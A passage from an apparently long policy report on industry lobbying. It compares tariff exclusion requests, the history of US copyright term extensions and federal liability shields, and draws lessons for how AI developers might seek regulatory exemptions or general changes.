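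In Yan's model, a company knows better than the government how much a tariff hurts, and lobbying costs a fixed amount. Only companies with a good deal at stake will pay it, so the government learns about the harm from both the decision to lobby and the lobbyists' evidence. It approves the request if relief then seems to serve its aims. When the model is fitted to the actual requests, lobbying reduces the total harm from the tariffs by about 18 percent. Part of the reduction comes from better-targeted relief, and the rest from a lower average tariff (20.7 percent instead of 24.3), because the government expects that a higher one would push more companies into costly lobbying.

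The 18 percent figure assumes that lobbying conveys information, and the model does not test this against bribery or favoritism. Some evidence supports the assumption. Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li studied 52,746 requests, and *Exclusions for Sale* (Xie 2025) summarizes their results. Lobbying, a supportive comment letter, and a professional representative were each associated with a 3.4 to 9.1 percent higher chance of approval. USTR also took longer over such requests, and when it refused them it was less likely to cite missing evidence. Lobbying on subjects other than trade made no difference.

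The information companies gave officials can explain why lobbying helped, but it doesn't easily explain the effect of donations. A company's donation to a candidate in 2016 doesn't show how much a tariff would hurt the company in 2019. Republican donors may have had better access to officials and so got their evidence read, which might explain why they did better than companies that gave nothing. But this doesn't explain why Democratic donors did worse than companies that gave nothing, so some favoritism seems likely. Information and favoritism probably both played a role, though how much each contributed is uncertain. All the evidence comes from one administration.

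The prospect of exemptions may have led the government to set higher tariffs. Chor, Grant and Li estimated that it set an average tariff of 21.5 percent because it expected to grant exemptions, and would otherwise have chosen 20.7 percent. They estimated the loss to society at $14.4 billion with exemptions and $11.9 billion without them. Yan's more favorable result is compatible with theirs because Yan asked what would happen if companies could request relief but not lobby for it, while Chor and his colleagues asked what would happen if there were no relief to request.

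Congress had long handled similar requests differently, suspending tariffs on particular products through bills that any member could block. Fotak and colleagues cite research on more than 1,400 of these bills from 1999 to 2006, which found that a suspension was less likely to pass if other companies objected. The contrast suggests that a company seeking relief for itself does better before an agency that decides case by case, with little oversight, than before a legislature where rivals can object.

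### What the studies suggest about AI developers

Most of these data concern trade, and none concern AI. If the same patterns hold for frontier models, the market's concentration should push developers toward lobbying alone. But the models are partly interchangeable, since a customer can often move a task from one developer's model to another's, and this should push developers toward lobbying together.

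Bombardini and Trebbi's estimates allow a rough guess at how much frontier AI developers will lobby alone rather than together. In their average industry, the four largest firms produced 40 percent of output. If the figure for frontier AI is 90 percent, the extra 50 points would add 3.5 to 4 points to the share of lobbying that companies do alone. Moving from the third of industries with the least substitutable products to the third with the most would subtract about 5 points. These effects would nearly cancel, leaving the share close to the average industry's two-thirds. A sensible guess from these data alone is that developers will do a good deal of lobbying both alone and together.

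A more serious problem with applying the trade results here is that a tariff helps a company by letting it raise its price, while relief from a safety rule or from lawsuits mostly helps by cutting its costs. If two products are close substitutes, a company that raises its price alone loses customers, but a company whose costs fall alone can take customers from its rival. The same invented demand figures show this reversal. The cost saving in the table assumes that the two companies compete on price and have no foreign rival.

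| Benefit, if the products are close substitutes | One company's gain if it alone benefits | One company's gain if both benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff of $1 per sale | $2.78 | $5.00 |
| Cost saving of $1 per sale | $4.20 | $1.62 |

In the second row the rival also loses about $2.05 if it is left out. So although interchangeable products favor joint lobbying in the trade data, the interchangeability of AI models may well favor exemptions for a single company if the aim is lighter regulation. It would also give the other developers a strong reason to oppose such an exemption or to demand the same one. The developers could then end up making an industry-wide request that none of them would have chosen first.

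Kim's work adds that what matters is whether a rival would share the benefit, which depends on the law's wording as well as the product. Two developers might sell nearly identical chatbots but train them differently, so a clause that relaxes a duty for one training method could benefit only one of them.

None of the studies tests the choice between an exemption and a change for everyone. A tariff on a whole industry's products is still an industry benefit, the third step of the scale. Companies could fill in a form to request relief from the China tariffs for their own product, but there was no form for ending the tariffs. Their 53,000 requests are good evidence that companies will use an exemption process when the government offers one, but poor evidence that they would have turned down a general repeal. The closest evidence is a survey by Kevin Hula, cited by Bombardini and Trebbi, which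 shows that companies mostly lobby together for general laws.

The tariff experience may be more informative about agencies that could license AI models or waive rules for them. If USTR is a guide, many developers would apply, and those with the right political connections would do somewhat better. The relief might not last, since USTR declined to extend 75 percent of the exemptions it had granted. The estimate by Chor, Grant and Li also suggests that officials who can waive a safety rule might write a stricter one than they otherwise would. A stricter rule could be an advantage for AI safety, unlike for tariffs, provided the waivers went to the developers that posed the least danger.

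## How copyright terms were extended

Copyright history is a better test of the forecasts than the tariff studies, because copyright owners could ask Congress for either a general change or an exemption. A copyright gives the owner of a book, song or film control over copying for a limited time, after which the work enters the public domain and anyone may use it. Congress has usually lengthened that time for all owners at once, but it has also done so for a single owner. If free riding pushes companies toward exemptions, the owners of valuable old works are likely to have asked for longer terms on those works alone.

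### General extensions and stopgaps

The first federal copyright law, in 1790, gave authors 14 years, renewable for another 14. Congress raised the maximum to 42 years in 1831 and to 56 in 1909, according to the Supreme Court's *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). Both extensions covered existing works as well as new ones. One congressman argued in 1831 that an author who had sold his work a week before the law passed should not be worse off than one who sold his the day after.

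By the 1960s Congress was working toward a complete revision of copyright law, and between 1962 and 1974 it passed nine stopgap laws that each briefly extended expiring copyrights. For example, a renewed copyright on a work published in 1907 would have expired in 1963. The stopgaps kept it in force until the 1976 Act, which gave older published works a total of 75 years of protection and so extended this copyright to 1982. The stopgaps belong at the class step of the scale because they helped only owners whose copyrights were about to lapse.

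The 1976 Act changed the general rules. It protected new works by individuals for the author's life plus 50 years. Works made for hire, which employees create for a company and which include most Hollywood films, got 75 years from publication. Life plus 50 was the standard of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which gave Congress a public reason for the longer term.

Opponents of the 1998 extension later cited the nine stopgaps as evidence that Congress had begun extending copyrights far more often than before. The government replied that they were placeholders until the 1976 Act was ready, and the Supreme Court agreed. Owners of old works still received up to 14 extra years, followed by a longer term.

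### A private law for one book

In 1971, during the stopgap years, Congress also extended the copyright of a single book, *Science and Health*, the central text of Christian Science. Only the 1906 edition was still under copyright, and since 56 years from 1906 ran out in 1962, the stopgaps must have extended that copyright too. Private Law 92-60 gave the trustees under the will of Mary Baker Eddy, the church's founder, 75 years of protection for every edition, including some that had been in the public domain for decades and one from 1910 that had never been copyrighted. The protection was to last until 2046, whereas the 1906 edition's copyright would have expired in 1981 under the general law.

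This was a rare extension at the first step of the scale. *United Christian Scientists v. Christian Science Board of Directors* (1987), the D.C. Circuit decision that struck the law down, cites committee reports that found only nine earlier private copyright laws, none of them from the twentieth century. Senator Burdick, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, told his colleagues that where the aim of a copyright is profit, "there is no justification for continuing copyright beyond its normal term". He thought the church was different because it wanted to protect readers from inaccurate editions.

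A dissenting group of Christian Scientists, which wanted to distribute recordings of the 1910 edition, sued in 1983. The court held that the law violated the First Amendment's ban on establishing a religion, because Congress had the religious purpose of helping the church keep its doctrine pure and the law's main effect was to advance one denomination. It counted against the law that it covered only one church's copyright. The court reasoned that a church may hold an ordinary copyright because the same protection is open to a broad class of religious and nonreligious owners.

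A film studio with a private extension could not have lost on these grounds, and the court did not decide the plaintiffs' separate claim that the law exceeded Congress's copyright power. So the case is poor evidence that one-company extensions are illegal. Burdick's remark is more relevant to the forecasts. If the sponsor of a private extension thought a commercial owner could not justify one, a company like Disney would have had little hope of getting its own.

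### Who wanted twenty more years

By the 1990s, works from the 1920s were nearing the end of their 75-year copyright terms. The U.S. *Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act* (1998) added 20 years to every copyright still in force and to every future one. New works by individuals are now protected for the author's life plus 70 years, and works made for hire usually for 95 years from publication. As a result, nothing then under copyright would enter the public domain for two decades, according to *Eldred Golan and their Aftermath* (2024).

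The House debate in the Congressional Record (1998) leaves little doubt that the entertainment industry wanted the extension. Representative James Sensenbrenner called it "a top priority for the entertainment industry", and another supporter mentioned Sony, Disney and the music licensing company BMI. The Act is named after Sonny Bono, a songwriter and congressman who had sponsored an earlier version and died that January. His widow and successor, Mary Bono, told the House that he had wanted copyright to last forever. Her staff had advised her that this would violate the Constitution, so she pointed to a proposal by Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, for a term of "forever less one day".

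Only a few of the works still had commercial value. Rappaport (1998), in *Copyright Term Extension*, a report by the research service that advises Congress, sampled books, songs and films from 1922 to 1941 and checked which were still on sale. The report estimated that these works would bring their owners about $50 million a year by 2002 and about $330 million a year by 2017. Breyer (2003), dissenting from the Supreme Court's later ruling on the Act in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, estimated that about 2 percent of copyrights aged 55 to 75 years still earned royalties.

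Other figures support this estimate. In *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, a brief to the Court, 17 economists including Akerlof and Arrow (2002) cite a study in which owners had renewed fewer than 15 percent of copyrights. Of the renewed copyrights, 11 percent of those for books, 12 percent for music and 26 percent for films still had some commercial value in 1998. Multiplying these rates implies that at most about 2 percent of books and songs and 4 percent of films were renewed and still had commercial value.

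For most of the other works, owners gained nothing from the longer term, but anyone who wanted to use a work still had to ask permission. Breyer cited an estimate that about 350,000 works at least 75 years old would still be under copyright by 2018. One digital archive of Southern history had spent about a dozen hours per work clearing the rights.

Some members of Congress wanted to charge owners a fee for the extra years, in most versions only for works made for hire. Rappaport reasoned that owners would pay only for works worth more than the fee and let the others enter the public domain, so the extension would have gone mainly to the small class of valuable works. By May 1998, however, nobody had introduced such a bill in that Congress.

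The fee shows why the owners of valuable works had little to gain from a targeted extension. A studio with a popular film from 1928 loses nothing if a forgotten novel also gets 20 more years, so it has no reason to pay to keep the novel out. Free riders were not a serious obstacle either. A company with a hypothetical 5 percent of the royalties in Rappaport's estimate would have received about $2.5 million a year by 2002 and $16 million by 2017. Hansen and colleagues found that the large companies that lobbied in 1999–2000 spent an average of $1.0 million, so a single large owner could sensibly have paid for a good part of the campaign. The group was probably "privileged" in Olson's terms, and it sought a collective good, as his theory predicts.

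### Europe as the public reason

Supporters needed arguments that did not mention the owners' profits. *Copyright Term Extension and Music Licensing* (Schrader 1998), another report for Congress, lists two main ones. The first was that people were living longer, so fairness to authors' heirs required a longer term. The second, which House members repeated throughout the debate, was about trade. In 1993 the European Union had told its member states to protect works for the author's life plus 70 years, and to deny the extra years to works from countries that did not offer the same. Unless Congress extended the American term, American owners would lose European royalties that European owners kept.

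The argument about European royalties supports only part of the extension that the 1998 Act gave George Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue*. Under the old American law, copyright in the 1924 piece would have ended in 1999. Gershwin died in 1937, so Europe's term of life plus 70 years ran until 2007, but the EU's rule let European countries stop protecting the piece once its American copyright ended. Congress had to extend the American copyright only to 2007 to save those eight years of European royalties, but the Act extended it to 2019.

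Breyer pointed out in his dissent that American and European terms now match for new works by individuals. For works made for hire and everything from before 1978, the American term is 95 years, while comparable European terms vary from 50 years to life plus 70. He thought these were most of the works that still had commercial value. The argument for matching European terms therefore justified only part of what the owners got. It also supported a general law much better than a private one, because the complaint was about how Europe treated American authors as a group.

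### What the other groups got

Several groups wanted something in return for the extension, and the statute records how each of them did.

| Group | What it got in the 1998 Act | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright owners | 20 more years on all existing and future copyrights | Everyone |
| Authors and heirs who had sold rights before 1978 | A new chance to take the rights back for the added 20 years, except in works made for hire | Class |
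| Bars and restaurants under 3,750 square feet, and shops under 2,000 | No license fees for music from a radio or television; larger places also qualify if they use few speakers and screens | Class |
| Libraries, archives and nonprofit schools acting as such | Permission to copy works in their last 20 years of copyright for preservation, scholarship or research, if no copy is on sale at a reasonable price | Class |
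| Screenwriters, directors and performers | A statement that film owners should negotiate with them over the extra royalties | None |

Bars and restaurants won the most. They had to pay songwriters' licensing societies for playing the radio to customers, and their trade associations had sought relief for years. The associations tied their bill to the extension, arguing that users of music deserved something in exchange for the added 20 years. Copyright owners denied that the bills were linked, but in March 1998 the House voted 297–112 to add the restaurants' provisions to the extension bill.

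Administration officials warned that the exemption might violate American treaty obligations. The Senate got some of it removed, including binding arbitration over fees and a clause protecting landlords, but the rest stayed. In *Copyright Legislation*, a speech to the Senate, Thompson (1998) called the music provisions "indefensible" but "a necessary cost" of getting the extension. This is unusually direct evidence that passing a general change can require granting an exemption.

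Olson's theory would not have predicted that the restaurants would do so well. There were many of them, and the average restaurant paid about $400 a year in fees, according to one congressman who opposed the exemption. But their owners already belonged to associations such as the National Restaurant Association, which could lobby for them at little extra cost, and the restaurants had voters in every district. Songwriters, whose royalties averaged less than $5,000 a year by Thompson's figure, paid for much of the concession.

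The libraries' exemption hardly affected copyright owners, since it excludes any work still in normal commercial use. An owner can also end the exemption for a particular work by filing a notice that the work is on sale. Breyer doubted that anyone building a digital archive could rely on the exemption.

Screenwriters, directors and performers did worst under this Act. They seldom own the films they work on, and they wanted a share of the extra royalties, but Congress only expressed its "sense" that the owners should bargain with them in good faith. Schrader notes, however, that the House version's clause on residuals, the payments film workers receive when a film is reused, became law that year in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, better known for its safe harbor for internet services.

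These concessions match each group's power to hold up the bill much better than they match what each group stood to lose. The extension threatened libraries directly and restaurants hardly at all, since the restaurants' complaint about fees was years older. Film workers probably had the least power to hold up the bill, because they could gain from the extension only if it passed.

### The economists' brief and *Eldred v. Ashcroft*

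Eric Eldred, who published public domain books online, challenged the Act in court along with other people and businesses that relied on old works. They accepted life plus 70 years for new works but argued that Congress could not extend existing copyrights. The Constitution allows copyright only for "limited Times", and in their view a term that Congress can keep extending is not limited.

The 17 economists, including Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, who disagreed on much of economic policy, filed their brief in support of Eldred. They asked how much an extra 20 years would encourage an author to write. Suppose an author publishes a book, lives another 30 years, and the book earns a steady $1 a year. The royalties would last 80 years under the old law and 100 under the new one. Money that arrives decades from now is worth much less today, because a smaller sum invested now would grow to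 the same amount. At 7 percent interest, the first 80 years of royalties are worth $14.22 today and the extra 20 years are worth less than five cents, so the extension raises the author's reward by 0.33 percent.

The result depends on the interest rate. Rappaport used 4 percent and found that extending royalties from 75 years to 95 added about 3 percent to their present value. But both calculations assume that the book keeps selling for a century, which hardly any book does. Akerlof and colleagues pointed out that the extension could not encourage anyone to create works that already existed. It gave the owners of those works a windfall, and consumers bore the cost.

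Film companies had a better reply: a longer copyright would make it profitable to restore and reissue old films. Breyer was unconvinced and cited film preservationists who had found that only 63 of 1,200 silent films from the 1920s still under copyright were available on disc, and who said the extension would stop them from copying the others. Copyright had already lasted 75 years by then without bringing most of these films back, so the companies' argument probably holds for only a few titles.

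The Supreme Court upheld the Act by seven votes to two in January 2003. The majority held that Congress needed only a rational basis, and the European directive was a key factor in providing one. Although the majority also relied on the practice of every Congress since 1790 of giving existing works the same terms as new ones, which might suggest that only a general law would survive in court, it cited early laws extending individual patents and copyrights as favorable precedent. A commercial owner could probably have legally sought either a general or an individual extension, so the reasons for choosing a general one were mostly political.

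The libraries' exemption did not win their lasting support. The American Association of Law Libraries (2002) joined historians and other library groups in a brief supporting Eldred, less than four years after the Act granted the exemption.

### Why no further extension came

In 1998 Mary Bono suggested that the House might look at Valenti's proposal in the next Congress. Congress passed no further general extension, and works from 1923 entered the public domain on January 1, 2019. Copyright owners still had reason to want another extension, because 20 more years would have protected the same popular works again, although many had lost value with age.

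Any explanation of why a law was never passed is partly a guess, because no document can show the reason. The simplest explanation is that the public reason for it no longer applied, since Europe had kept its term for authors at life plus 70 and Congress had no gap left to close.

The opposition had also changed. In 1998 the opponents with the most votes behind them were restaurants, which wanted cheaper music and did not object to longer copyrights. By 2002 the briefs on Eldred's side came from people who cared about the public domain itself, including librarians, art scholars, film preservationists and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library. They lost the case, but they had learned to work together. Ten years later the film and music industries faced opponents with far more money and reach. In January 2012 Wikipedia blacked out its site for a day and Google collected signatures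 against two antipiracy bills that the industries wanted. Congress shelved both bills within days.

Those bills were about websites, so the same companies might not have fought over copyright terms. But copyright owners considering a new extension had to expect that they might, or that they would demand something valuable for staying out. A few hundred dollars a year per restaurant would have looked cheap by comparison. The history fits the forecast that requests depend on the opposition, but the kind of opposition also matters. An exemption can satisfy opponents who want something of their own, but those who object to the main provision are harder to win over, and a company facing them may decide to ask for nothing.

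### How far the comparison with AI goes

The 1998 Act suggests that companies do not always seek exemptions when they can. The owners who gained most were few, but they backed a law that covered everyone because including others did them no harm and the public argument was about American authors in general. AI developers could be in the same position when a rule binds many industries. If they seek a general change, other groups are likely to make demands of their own. A bill to limit damages in all product cases, for instance, might pass only after groups such as doctors, insurers and trial lawyers had each won a clause for themselves, which would make the change less general than its sponsors intended.

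In copyright itself, developers want access to other people's works, so their closest counterparts in 1998 are the restaurants, which got a narrow exemption by attaching it to a bill that copyright owners badly wanted. Developers may look for a similar opportunity when they make requests about training data.

The comparison with copyright is much weaker for safety and liability rules. A studio with an old film has little reason to mind whether other owners also get longer terms, but AI developers compete for the same customers, so general relief should appeal to them less than it did to copyright owners.

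Copyright extensions and liability shields also harm different people. A longer copyright term makes some books and films slightly more expensive and stops some projects, such as a planned edition of Ravel's sheet music that Breyer mentions, but it has no injured victims. A liability shield takes compensation away from people who have been hurt, and they can testify before a committee with a lawyer beside them. Developers who expect a general limit on lawsuits to pass as easily as the 1998 extension would be relying on a case that had no such witnesses.

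## How industries won protection from lawsuits

In May 1996 President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have limited lawsuits over almost every product sold in the United States. He had heard from people injured by defective products and thought the bill would harm them too much. Before he left office he signed at least eight laws that protected narrower groups from lawsuits, including volunteers, food donors and suppliers of materials for medical implants. This suggests that a targeted liability shield is easier to win than a general limit on lawsuits, although there are some exceptions.

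### The general bill of 1996

Most injury claims fall under tort law, which lets the victim of a civil wrong such as negligence sue for damages. Tort law is nearly all state law. *Products Liability* (Cohen 2003) explains that legal changes since the 1960s made it much easier to win damages for defective products. The main change was strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Many states began to limit these claims in the 1980s, and manufacturers also asked Congress for nationwide limits.

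Congress has mostly passed narrow laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Reform Legislation*, a 2010 survey of selected statutes, lists 28 laws. Two of them helped injured people, and two mainly changed which court hears a case. The other 24 protect particular groups, such as teachers or airlines, or address a particular event, such as the computer failures that people feared at the start of 2000. None caps damages for defendants in general.

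The 1996 bill, H.R. 956, covered product liability suits on any legal theory, except those over commercial losses. It would have limited punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, and barred suits over many goods more than 15 years old. It would also have ended joint liability for noneconomic harm such as pain. If a jury awarded $1 million for pain and found a bankrupt manufacturer 70 percent at fault and a solvent parts maker 30 percent, the victim could collect the full $1 million from the parts maker under the traditional rule, but only $300,000 under the bill.

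The House first passed such a bill in March 1995, approving the initial version 265–161, according to *Product Liability Law in the Federal Arena*. A year later the Senate passed the compromise version 59–40, as The Rose Sheet's *President Clinton set to veto product liability act* reported, and the House passed it 259–158, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 976*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Supporters had fallen seven votes short of that in the Senate and 19 short in the House, and the House's attempt to override failed.

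In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Product Liability Legislation*, Clinton (1996) objected that the bill replaced state law only where state law favored consumers. He also complained that the final negotiations had widened the bill. He thought the new text might limit suits against a dealer who knowingly sold a gun to a felon, or a bar that kept serving an obviously drunk customer. Because the bill was general, it had brought in defendants whom few legislators wanted to help, which gave him an easy reason to veto it.

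Senator Bob Dole, who was about to run against Clinton, instead blamed trial lawyers, accusing them of "calling the shots at the White House" in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Vetoes Bill to Limit Product-Liability Lawsuits*. Trial lawyers did oppose the bill, but if they had controlled the president, they would presumably have stopped him from signing the narrower laws too. More likely, they fought hardest against the bill that threatened most of their business.

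One part of the bill, which protected companies that supply materials for implants, later passed on its own. BioCentury's *U.S. Congress regulatory update* (1996) reported that sponsors had added it to H.R. 956 from a separate bill. These suppliers had begun refusing to sell to implant makers for fear of lawsuits. Supporters of the general bill used the industry's sympathetic case to argue for it. During the Senate debate, the Congressional Record printed a plea for changes "to protect everyone" from a mother whose daughter depended on an implant.

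Clinton called the implant provisions "laudable" but wanted them to exclude negligent suppliers. In 1998 he signed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects a supplier from most implant suits unless it made or sold the implant or delivered materials that failed the agreed specifications. The law does not cover the silicone in breast implants, whose recipients were then the best-organized group of implant plaintiffs. This is the closest example in the record to a controlled comparison, because the same president rejected the provisions in a general bill and accepted a version of them alone. However, the 1998 law was slightly different, and a different Congress passed it.

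### Seven shields compared

The table compares seven federal shields. The second column places each beneficiary on the scale of targeting.

| Law | Who benefited | What prompted it | What the industry gave | What happened to victims' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price–Anderson Act, 1957 | Nuclear power companies and their suppliers (industry) | Companies would not build reactors without a limit | Private insurance, and later a shared industry fund | One pool pays them, up to a limit |
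| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, 1986 | Makers and givers of listed vaccines (industry) | Lawsuits drove makers out of the market | A tax on each dose, and safety reporting | They go first to a no-fault fund |
| General Aviation Revitalization Act, 1994 | Makers of small planes and their parts (industry) | Production collapsed | Only a promise to build planes again | They end once the plane or part is 18 years old |
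| Section 230, 1996 | Online services and their users (industry) | A court held a service liable for a user's post | Nothing | Only the author of the post is liable |
| Copyright safe harbor, 1998 | Online services that meet conditions (class) | Services feared liability for users' copying | Removal of copied material on notice | Owners get removal, and damages mostly from the user |
| SAFETY Act, 2002 | Sellers of approved anti-terrorism products (one company at a time) | Sellers feared lawsuits after September 11 | Insurance and a government review | Damages stop at the insured amount |
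| Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, 2005 | Makers and sellers of guns (industry) | Cities sued gun makers | Locks supplied with handguns | Courts dismiss most suits over criminal misuse |

### Nuclear power and vaccines

When Congress took up nuclear liability, private companies had not yet built a nuclear plant. The industry's supporters said companies would never build one without a limit on liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Insurers offered $60 million of coverage per plant, but a government report in March 1957 had estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage.

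The Price–Anderson Act required each operator to buy the private insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and limited everyone's total liability to the sum of the two. Victims of the worst accident could therefore have recovered at most eight cents per dollar of property damage. A congressional staff director chose the $500 million as a midpoint between an industry that wanted unlimited coverage and legislators who wanted none. According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, the bill passed "with little controversy or discussion". Nobody organized against it because there were no identifiable victims yet.

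The insurance covers whoever is liable, including a company that supplied a faulty valve, so victims can claim on one pool of money instead of working out which supplier to sue. In 1966 Congress also made operators give up some of their legal defenses after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove negligence.

The nuclear industry's share of the liability grew over time. A White House memo in the Ford Library shows that in the mid-1970s the government was still responsible for $435 million of the $560 million limit. Congress then began to replace the government's share with the industry's own money. If an accident at one plant exhausts its insurance, the owners of all the others must now pay up to $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion across about 95 reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can add another 5 percent, and Congress must decide on any further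 relief. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that the liability limit still spares the industry the full cost of a major accident. No accident has been costly enough to reach the limit. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million.

Vaccine makers won protection from lawsuits after years of being sued. In the early 1980s, parents of children who had fallen ill after the whooping cough vaccine began filing hundreds of suits a year. Two of the three American makers left the market, and in 1984 doctors ran short of the vaccine. Parents wanted faster compensation, the remaining maker wanted protection, and public health officials wanted enough vaccine, so Congress could give each of them something.

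Under the 1986 law, a family must first claim against a federal fund. The family does not have to prove that the maker did anything wrong, and if the illness is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the court presumes the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. The law limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000, which Congress has never raised although prices have roughly tripled. A family that rejects the result may still sue the maker, but with fewer arguments. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that such a family cannot claim the vaccine's design was defective.

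When Congress feared an emergency, it gave the same industry stronger protection from lawsuits and treated victims less generously. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 lets the health secretary remove liability for pandemic vaccines and drugs, except for willful misconduct, by declaring an emergency. The act also set up a compensation fund, but the Congressional Research Service notes that victims can draw on it only if Congress appropriates the money.

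### Small aircraft, online services and guns

Small-plane makers won protection from lawsuits while making almost no written concessions. American companies shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1993, and they blamed the drop on lawsuits over decades-old planes. A 1994 law bars suits against the maker of a small plane once the plane is 18 years old, though the 18 years start over for any new part. If a plane delivered in 1990 crashes in 2009 because of a design flaw, the passengers' families can sue the pilot's estate or a careless mechanic but not the maker. The law does not protect a maker that hid safety information from regulators, and people hurt on the ground can still sue.

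Cessna stopped building piston-engined planes in 1986. It promised to start again if the bill passed, and it did. Falling demand had also contributed to the collapse in production, and a strong economy helped the recovery, so the law was probably only part of the reason production recovered. Clinton signed this 18-year limit for one product, but two years later he cited a 15-year limit covering many products as one reason for vetoing a broader bill.

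Online services won two protections less than three years apart, and the difference between them supports the forecast that AI developers' requests will depend on the opposition they face. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had cleared a rival that did not review posts, so services that moderated faced more legal risk. Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, removed that risk by providing that no online service or user counts as the publisher of what someone else posts. The House approved the proposal 420–4.

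Online services did not have to do anything to qualify for protection from lawsuits. The people who would later be defamed online by strangers did not yet know it would happen to them, and they had no lobby. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that AOL was not liable to a man whom anonymous posts had falsely linked to the Oklahoma City bombing, even though he had told the company the posts were false.

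Copyright owners did have a lobby, and Section 230 did not change intellectual property law, so online services needed separate protection from claims over songs and pictures that their users copied. Film and music companies wanted Congress to ban breaking digital locks, but telephone companies and online services would not support the ban without that protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 included both. A service that hosts users' files escapes damages only if it removes infringing material after a complaint, closes the accounts of repeat offenders and does not knowingly leave infringing copies up. A copyright owner can usually get a copy taken down within days, but has to seek compensation from the user who posted it.

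Companies apply for SAFETY Act protection one product or service at a time. If the Department of Homeland Security approves an application, for a scanner or a guard service for example, it sets the insurance the company must carry, and after a terrorist attack the company owes no more than that amount. Victims must sue in federal court, cannot win punitive damages, and have their awards reduced by what their own insurers pay. Each approval benefits only the applicant, so other companies cannot free ride on it. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM Resorts sued victims to establish that its security contractor's approval barred their claims. MGM settled for about $800 million before any court decided the question.

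Gun makers could not plausibly threaten to stop selling, but they had millions of organized customers. From 1998 more than thirty cities and counties sued them, often for creating a public nuisance, the same kind of claim California brought against OpenAI in 2026. A first bill to stop the suits failed in the Senate in 2004, when opponents attached gun-control amendments and its own sponsors turned against it. In 2005 Congress passed a law that bars suits over the criminal misuse of guns, with six exceptions. It also required courts to dismiss cases already under way.

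The gun industry's main concession was a rule that sellers provide a lock or other safety device with each handgun, and even that came with immunity for owners who use the device. The exceptions to the industry's own immunity have mattered more to victims. One covers companies that break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on it to win a $73 million settlement from Remington's insurers in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court threw out Mexico's suit against American gun makers.

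### General changes that passed and shields that failed

Some general changes have passed. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 covers publicly traded companies in every industry. It required investors to state detailed facts pointing to fraud before they could demand a company's documents, and it gave companies a safe harbor for forecasts that carry proper warnings. Clinton vetoed this bill too, and Congress overrode him within days.

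Trial lawyers opposed the bill, as they had in the fight over product liability, so their opposition alone cannot explain the different result. The victims were also different. Shareholders who sue over a misleading forecast have lost money but have not been physically injured, and some of them still own shares in the company that would pay. Federal regulators also kept their power to punish fraud, which made it easier to argue that the law would not let wrongdoers escape.

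The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 sends most class actions worth more than $5 million to federal courts, which business groups considered less favorable to plaintiffs. An earlier version fell one vote short in the Senate in 2003. Like the securities act, the 2005 act changed how people sue and left the underlying duties mostly unchanged. It can still end small claims in practice. If a court refuses to let a million customers sue together over $50 each, few of them would hire a lawyer to sue alone.

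The largest body of general changes comes from state legislatures. The Illinois legislature found in 1995 that more than twenty states limited noneconomic damages in some form. Clinton's complaint that Congress was intruding on state authority doesn't apply to a state's own law, and business groups can try fifty legislatures instead of one. A developer that wanted general limits on lawsuits would probably do better in the states than in Congress.

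Industries have also failed to win protection from lawsuits, even when they offered a lot in return. In 1997 the tobacco companies agreed with state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and restrict their advertising. In return they wanted Congress to end class actions, bar punitive damages for past conduct and cap their annual payments to victims. Senators raised the payment to about $516 billion and then voted to remove the cap. The companies had already withdrawn their support and begun a costly advertising campaign against the bill. It failed in June 1998 on a vote of 57 to 42, three short of the 60 it needed. That November the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion, and smokers could still sue.

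By then tobacco had almost no supporters outside the states that grew it, and opponents who thought the companies would pay anything kept asking for more. A 2006 bill to replace asbestos suits with a $140 billion fund, paid for by the companies and insurers that victims were suing, failed for a different reason. In February it fell two votes short of the sixty it needed to overcome a budget objection. Some companies that faced few claims had lobbied against it because they would have paid more into the fund than they expected to lose in court. This fits Posner's point that groups with similar interests agree more easily. Trial lawyers also opposed the bill, and some senators feared that the fund would run out and leave taxpayers to pay the rest.

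### Why a list of enacted shields misleads

The Congressional Research Service's survey covers only laws that passed, so counting them would overstate how often industries succeed. Doctors and their insurers repeatedly asked Congress for limits on malpractice suits and never got them. Nobody keeps a list of the requests that died in committee or that lobbyists advised against making. If 24 industries won protection, the success rate would be 100 percent if only those 24 had asked, but 10 percent if 240 had.

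The comparison with general reform has a related flaw, because dozens of industries could seek shields but there was only one general product liability bill, which sponsors reintroduced for years. If every attempt, narrow or general, had a 20 percent chance of success, twenty industries trying once each would win about four shields, while a single general attempt would probably fail. A long list of shields and a vetoed general bill could therefore appear even if targeting gave no advantage. The history of the implant provisions avoids this problem, so it is better evidence than the count of shields.

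Some protections also don't last. The Homeland Security Act of November 2002 contained a late addition protecting the makers of vaccine ingredients from lawsuits. The provision drew a public outcry, and Congress repealed it within three months.

### State bans on special legislation

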